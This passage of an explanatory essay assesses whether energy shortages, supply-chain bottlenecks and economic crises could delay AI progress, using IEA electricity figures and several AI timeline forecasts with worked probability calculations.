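| World demand | about 32,300 |
| Growth in solar generation | 600 |
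| All data centres | 485 |
| AI-focused data centres | at most about 210 |
| Growth in data-centre use | about 70 |

Solar power thus grew in one year by more than the total consumption of the world's data centres, and by more than eight times the growth in that consumption.

The figure for AI-focused data centres is an upper limit. Their electricity consumption rose by 50% in 2025, so the increase made up a third of that year's total. Consumption by all data centres rose by about 70 TWh. If ordinary data centres used at least as much as the year before, AI-focused ones added at most about 70 TWh and used at most about 210 TWh in total. That is 44% of data-centre electricity and about 0.65% of the world's. The limit does not include AI that runs in ordinary data centres.

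Robin suggested in 2022 that improving efficiency would weaken any limit energy placed on AI. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has since fallen at least tenfold a year. But people have also turned to video generation, step-by-step reasoning and AI agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer. Total energy use has kept rising, and the IEA expects data centres to use about 3% of the world's electricity by 2030.

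The main difficulty is getting enough power to one place quickly. The IEA found that data centres accounted for half of the growth in US electricity use in 2025. Developers can build a data centre faster than grid companies can build the lines and substations to supply it, so many American developers have planned their own gas-fired power stations. Satellite images suggest that about a fifth of these projects have begun clearing land or building.

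Generating on site is costly because the operator needs spare machines to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. The IEA calculated that developers must install 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses, or 130 to 170 megawatts for a 100-megawatt site. Turbines are also scarce. Orders rose by 70% in 2025, and it is unclear whether buying turbines lets a developer open any sooner than waiting for the grid.

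The IEA judges that these bottlenecks have made the fastest scenarios for data-centre growth less likely. Shortages of energy equipment are therefore already holding AI back to some degree, but Biteau stressed a different cause. The fuel exists, and developers are waiting for wires, turbines and permits.

### Chips, memory and the causes of scarcity

Biteau's worry about long supply chains has held up better than his oil forecast. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including those that train leading AI models, and imports nearly all of its fuel. Much of its electricity comes from liquefied gas, some of it from Qatar, and the island can store only a few weeks' supply. Backup generators would cover the one-minute blackout in Biteau's example, but they could not keep a chip industry running through a long blockade.

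Data centres also need transformers and power electronics that depend on materials from a few producers, notably China, and governments have restricted trade in some of these materials. Biteau had warned that China might cut its exports. Such a cut could delay AI even if the metals were still plentiful in the ground.

The clearest shortage of 2026 was in memory chips. The IEA reported in April that high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI processors need, had become scarce over the previous six months and would probably stay scarce until at least the end of 2027. The shortage therefore began before the war on Iran.

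Biteau had imagined a crisis breaking supply chains and leaving AI short of parts. This shortage arose while spending on AI was rising fast, and it would probably ease if a recession made investors stop funding AI.

Memory, turbines and grid connections are in short supply because the AI boom has raised demand faster than manufacturers and grid companies can expand. These shortages ease as suppliers build more. As a resource is depleted, however, producers sell less no matter how much buyers offer, because it has become harder to extract. War and policy can also cut output, as they did in the Gulf and in Russia, even when the resource is no harder to extract. Of the constraints recorded since 2022, only the decline of ageing oilfields is plainly a case of depletion, and until the war, drillers were more than making up for it.

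Demand and depletion could still reinforce each other. AI companies and clean energy builders buy much of the same equipment, and both need copper. If ores get poorer while both industries keep expanding, prices will rise sooner than they would from growing demand or poorer ores alone, and the replacement of fossil fuels could slow down.

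## Forecasts: AI timelines, physical limits and AI as a source of energy solutions

Biteau accused longtermists of assuming that past growth will continue. Most people who forecast AI timelines, the dates by which AI will reach a stated level of ability, instead expect the supply of computing power to grow more slowly than it has. But the most detailed recent forecasts leave out the recession and broken supply chains that Biteau had in mind.

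### Slower growth, but still growth

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) tracks "effective compute", the calculation used to train an AI multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. In it, the forecasters warn that growth in compute and staff could slow as companies reach limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. Allowing for this slowdown made their forecast date for a superhuman programmer about a year later. Energy is only one of several reasons for that delay, and in most of their simulations software accounts for more than half of the progress.

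They still hold this view. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they expected growth in training compute and staff to slow.

Forecasters usually focus on chip-making as the limit. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. The *Compute Forecast* for a later scenario, Europe 2031, projects that growth will fall from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. In that forecast, AI data centres still grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 gigawatts in 2031.

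Drawing 370 gigawatts around the clock would use about 3,200 TWh a year, or a tenth of the electricity the world used in 2025. The IEA expects all data centres together to use 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. Solar generation would have to grow at its 2025 pace for five years to supply the increase. Data centres don't run at full power all the time, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that chip forecasters and energy forecasters expect different amounts of data centre growth.

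Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, extrapolates current trends assuming different levels of investment. It recorded the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations in February 2025 and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Weaker investment would lower the projected number, so this method can represent a mild recession but not the loss of the factories.

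In August 2026 the AI Futures Project clarified that its dates apply only if AI advances "as fast as is technically feasible". The forecasters gave government intervention as an example of what this excludes, but a depression or a war that closed chip factories would also violate that condition. Their dates therefore can't refute Biteau's claim. They show how much time there is for an energy crisis to happen first, but don't estimate how likely one is.

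### Multiplying in war and depression

One earlier forecast did include such shocks. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists ten conditions that must all be met and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were met.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
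| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

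For the last step, they assumed that a severe depression happens about once in 200 years, which gives roughly a 10% chance in 20 years. They also assumed that such a depression would have a 50% chance of delaying AGI past 2043. Biteau's figures imply about an 88% chance of a great energy-induced financial crisis within 20 years. If that crisis were as damaging as the depression they assumed, the last factor would fall from 95% to 56%, and the final estimate from 0.4% to about 0.24%.

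Removing the physical and economic obstacles makes little difference either. If there were certain to be enough chips and power, and war and depression were certain not to derail progress, the product of the ten probabilities would still be only 1.3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were pessimistic mostly because of the technical steps, above all the cost of running an AI that can do a person's work. They admitted that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number, but said they had made each one properly conditional on the rest.

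Allyn-Feuer and Sanders most feared a war over Taiwan. War has since broken out in the Gulf instead, and AI companies increased their spending during it. The same companies have begun the huge expansion of chips and power that the two gave a 46% chance of happening. The target remains far off because it requires AI and robots that do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. With 17 years to go, events haven't refuted the estimate, but the first technical steps look much more likely than they did in 2023.

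### The ten-year condition, four years on

Biteau thought an energy descent would change little if AGI was likely to arrive by about August 2032. The best measure of how fast AI is advancing is the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour.

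At that pace, the horizon would reach a working month of about 170 hours around September 2027, after another two and two-thirds doublings. These are largely software tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, so finishing them would not show that an AI can do most intellectual work.

Some forecasters think it will soon matter less, because AI will do the remaining research. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected that, unless people deliberately slowed progress substantially, an AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary would arrive in 2027.

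They changed their minds because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

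Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The AI Futures Project cited a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The two milestones are so similar that the gap suggests many of the academics had not thought the question through. In 2025 one sceptic gave a median of about 20 years for AI to do all the remote work that people can do, and a 30% chance that it would take ten years or less. The sceptic got about eight years by extrapolating the growth of chip revenue, then lengthened that estimate to allow for a slowdown like the one internet companies went through after 2000. These milestones are harder to reach than automating AI research, and probably closer to what Biteau meant by AGI.

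Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little and the general public even less. This is a reason to expect these milestones somewhat earlier, but errors over 18 months are weaker evidence about how long it will take to automate the last few occupations.

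So whether Biteau's condition is met depends on whose dates you believe. Neither Biteau nor these forecasters combined the AI dates with his crisis probabilities, but the calculation is simple. If the risk of a crisis is h each year, the chance of at least one in t years is

1 − (1 − h)^t

Biteau's estimate of a 70% probability within ten years corresponds to an annual probability, h, of about 11%. He also estimates 95% within 30 years, which requires h to be about 9% over the remaining 20 years.

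| AI milestone arrives | Whose date | Chance of a crisis first, from August 2022 | The same, from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Lifland and colleagues | 47% | 12% |
| August 2030 | An illustrative early date for AGI | 62% | 36% |
| August 2032 | Biteau's ten-year limit | 70% | 50% |
| August 2045 | The sceptic's 20-year median | 91% | 84% |
| August 2047 | AI academics surveyed in 2023 | 92% | 87% |

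The last column assumes that the crisis has not happened yet, which is right unless the oil shock of 2026 counts as one. Biteau's numbers implied a 40% chance that it would have happened by now. The calculation also spreads the risk evenly within each period, but a risk tied to oil depletion would presumably rise as production approached its peak.

The chance that a crisis stops or seriously delays AI is the chance that one occurs before the AI milestone, multiplied by the chance that it would have that effect. Biteau did not estimate the second factor. If it is 50%, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed for a severe depression, the result is 6% for a milestone at the end of 2027 and about 43% for one in 2047. If it is 10%, the results are about 1% and 9%. Disagreement over this factor matters as much as disagreement over dates.

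Past recessions give some reason to choose a low number. The IMF found that AI-related sectors of the US economy, such as data processing and computer systems design, kept growing substantially through the financial crisis of 2008–2009 and the pandemic recession of 2020. But those sectors sold established services, whereas AI companies now depend on investors' money, and neither recession involved a lasting energy shortage.

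### Doing more with the same chips

Suppose a crisis did stop the supply of chips from growing. The nearest thing to an estimate of the damage comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They treated the time horizon as a function of A × C, where C is the compute used for training and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. This gives

growth of time horizon = k × (growth of C + growth of A)

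where k measures how much the horizon gains from extra effective compute. Algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, which also need compute, and ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Under those assumptions the growth of A settles at a fixed multiple of the growth of experimental compute. If training and experiments expand together, halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon.

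To check their theory, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which used the same algorithms at every size. The theory requires the logarithm of time horizon to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently the makers had trained each size. The line flattened somewhat at the high end, and they called the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

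They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which the growth of compute slows after about 2028. In this forecast, an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80% of the time is delayed by seven years. This supports Biteau's point that a slowdown in hardware could delay AI by years, even without a crisis.

The projected dates are outdated because Whitfill and colleagues started from a doubling time of seven months, about twice what METR now reports. They also assumed that compute, not labour, limits research, which rules out AI doing research and speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips. When they included human researchers as a second input, halving compute growth still reduced time horizon growth by about 45%. They did not test the case in which AI does the research, which METR may have begun to observe at Anthropic.

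Better algorithms can make up for much of a hardware shortage, and in most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, software contributes more than extra compute does. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, the same training compute would do the work of about 43 times as much after three years. A company that could buy no new chips could keep improving its models for some time with the chips it already owned.

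But progress in algorithms depends on hardware too. The sceptic with the 20-year median argued that most of the important advances take large amounts of compute to discover and work only at large scale. In the equations above, researchers with a fixed number of chips keep finding improvements, but more slowly as ideas get harder to find. Companies also need chips to run their models for customers, and chips eventually fail. Better algorithms could sustain AI progress through a few years without new hardware, but they would help much less in Biteau's worst case, where the factories close for good and investors stop paying the researchers.

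### Could AI solve the energy problem first?

Unlike Biteau, many optimists expect AI to end energy scarcity. In the modest version of this view, AI predicts supply and demand so that grid operators can send more power through existing lines, and helps scientists search for battery materials or control a fusion reactor. In the ambitious version, AI runs the physical economy.

That version begins before useful robots exist. AI could double output per worker by coaching ordinary workers to perform like the best ones. Better-run firms might triple output, and office workers who lose their jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. Together these guesses give roughly a tenfold increase in physical production. Robots would then take over and build more robots and the power stations to run them.

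The proponents estimate how fast industry could grow from the output of existing factories. American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half as much as their buildings and machines, so they could double their factories and machines in about two years if they made nothing else. The proponents think a year might be enough with AI in charge. They see sunlight as the eventual limit, but a distant one, because using 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would provide some 500 times as much power as people use now.

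This shows that energy is physically abundant, as Denkenberger had already argued, but it is weaker evidence of how soon that energy could be used. Factory output does not convert dollar for dollar into working power stations, and a mine takes years to open. AI might speed up the design and paperwork, but concrete would still need time to set, and neighbours could still object. The proponents also doubt that resources will hold back growth, reasoning that they never have before, but Biteau rejects that inference.

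The evidence from 2026 gives little reason to expect AI to ease energy limits quickly. METR's estimate of doubled progress applies only to software research at one company. In construction, the companies with the best AI and the most money were still waiting for turbines and grid connections. If AI could already shorten those waits much, these companies would have been the first to benefit.

Cheaper energy and more efficient AI can also increase demand. In a long-term energy model of the United States that includes AI services, electricity use stays moderate if efficiency keeps improving. If the improvement slows, rising incomes push demand up strongly by mid-century, and higher electricity prices do little to restrain it. This matters for Biteau's argument because AI could add a lot of clean power and still leave other users short.

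Above all, AI would have to transform industry before the shortage begins in order to prevent it. If it can do so by the early 2030s, Biteau's ten-year condition already covers that case. If it takes until 2047, the robots would come too late to prevent the oil decline he expected, which would have begun years earlier. In the meantime, only the modest version could help, by using a limited supply more efficiently.

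### The question comes back

In 2025 a newcomer to another online forum asked how likely energy decline was to seriously delay or end AI development, a probability Biteau had not given. The newcomer pointed out that companies need oil to mine, process and ship the materials for data centres, as well as electricity to run them.

One respondent answered that oil is mainly a transport fuel and rarely makes electricity, so coal and gas are the better comparison. The respondent also dismissed forecasts of collapse in the tradition of *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of resource depletion, because their scenarios don't allow people to replace non-renewable resources with renewable ones. The respondent thought society clearly could solve the problem, but was unsure whether it would do so skilfully. This is a good reply about electricity, but the respondent doesn't address mining and shipping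 or give a probability that AI will be delayed.

In June 2026, a writer on Biteau's own forum noted that his series predated the AI build-out and was mainly about whether civilisation would survive. The writer complained that nobody had calculated the combined mineral demand of AI and the energy transition, and that the Europe 2031 scenario ignored the physical systems its build-out would draw on. The second complaint is overstated. The scenario counts lithography machines and allows for shortages of memory and chip packaging, but it doesn't count copper or explain where 370 gigawatts of power would come from.

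Copper was one of Biteau's main examples. Chilean mines used 46% more energy in 2013 than in 2003 and produced 30% more metal, so each tonne took about 12% more energy. At that rate, poorer ore would raise costs steadily but would do little to stop companies from building data centres by 2032.

Biteau had hoped that a decline in energy supply might allow more time by slowing dangerous technology. Biteau's more original point was that a shortage too mild to stop AI could still weaken the governments and companies that are supposed to control it. AI safety researchers generally assume that institutions will keep working and supply chains will hold.
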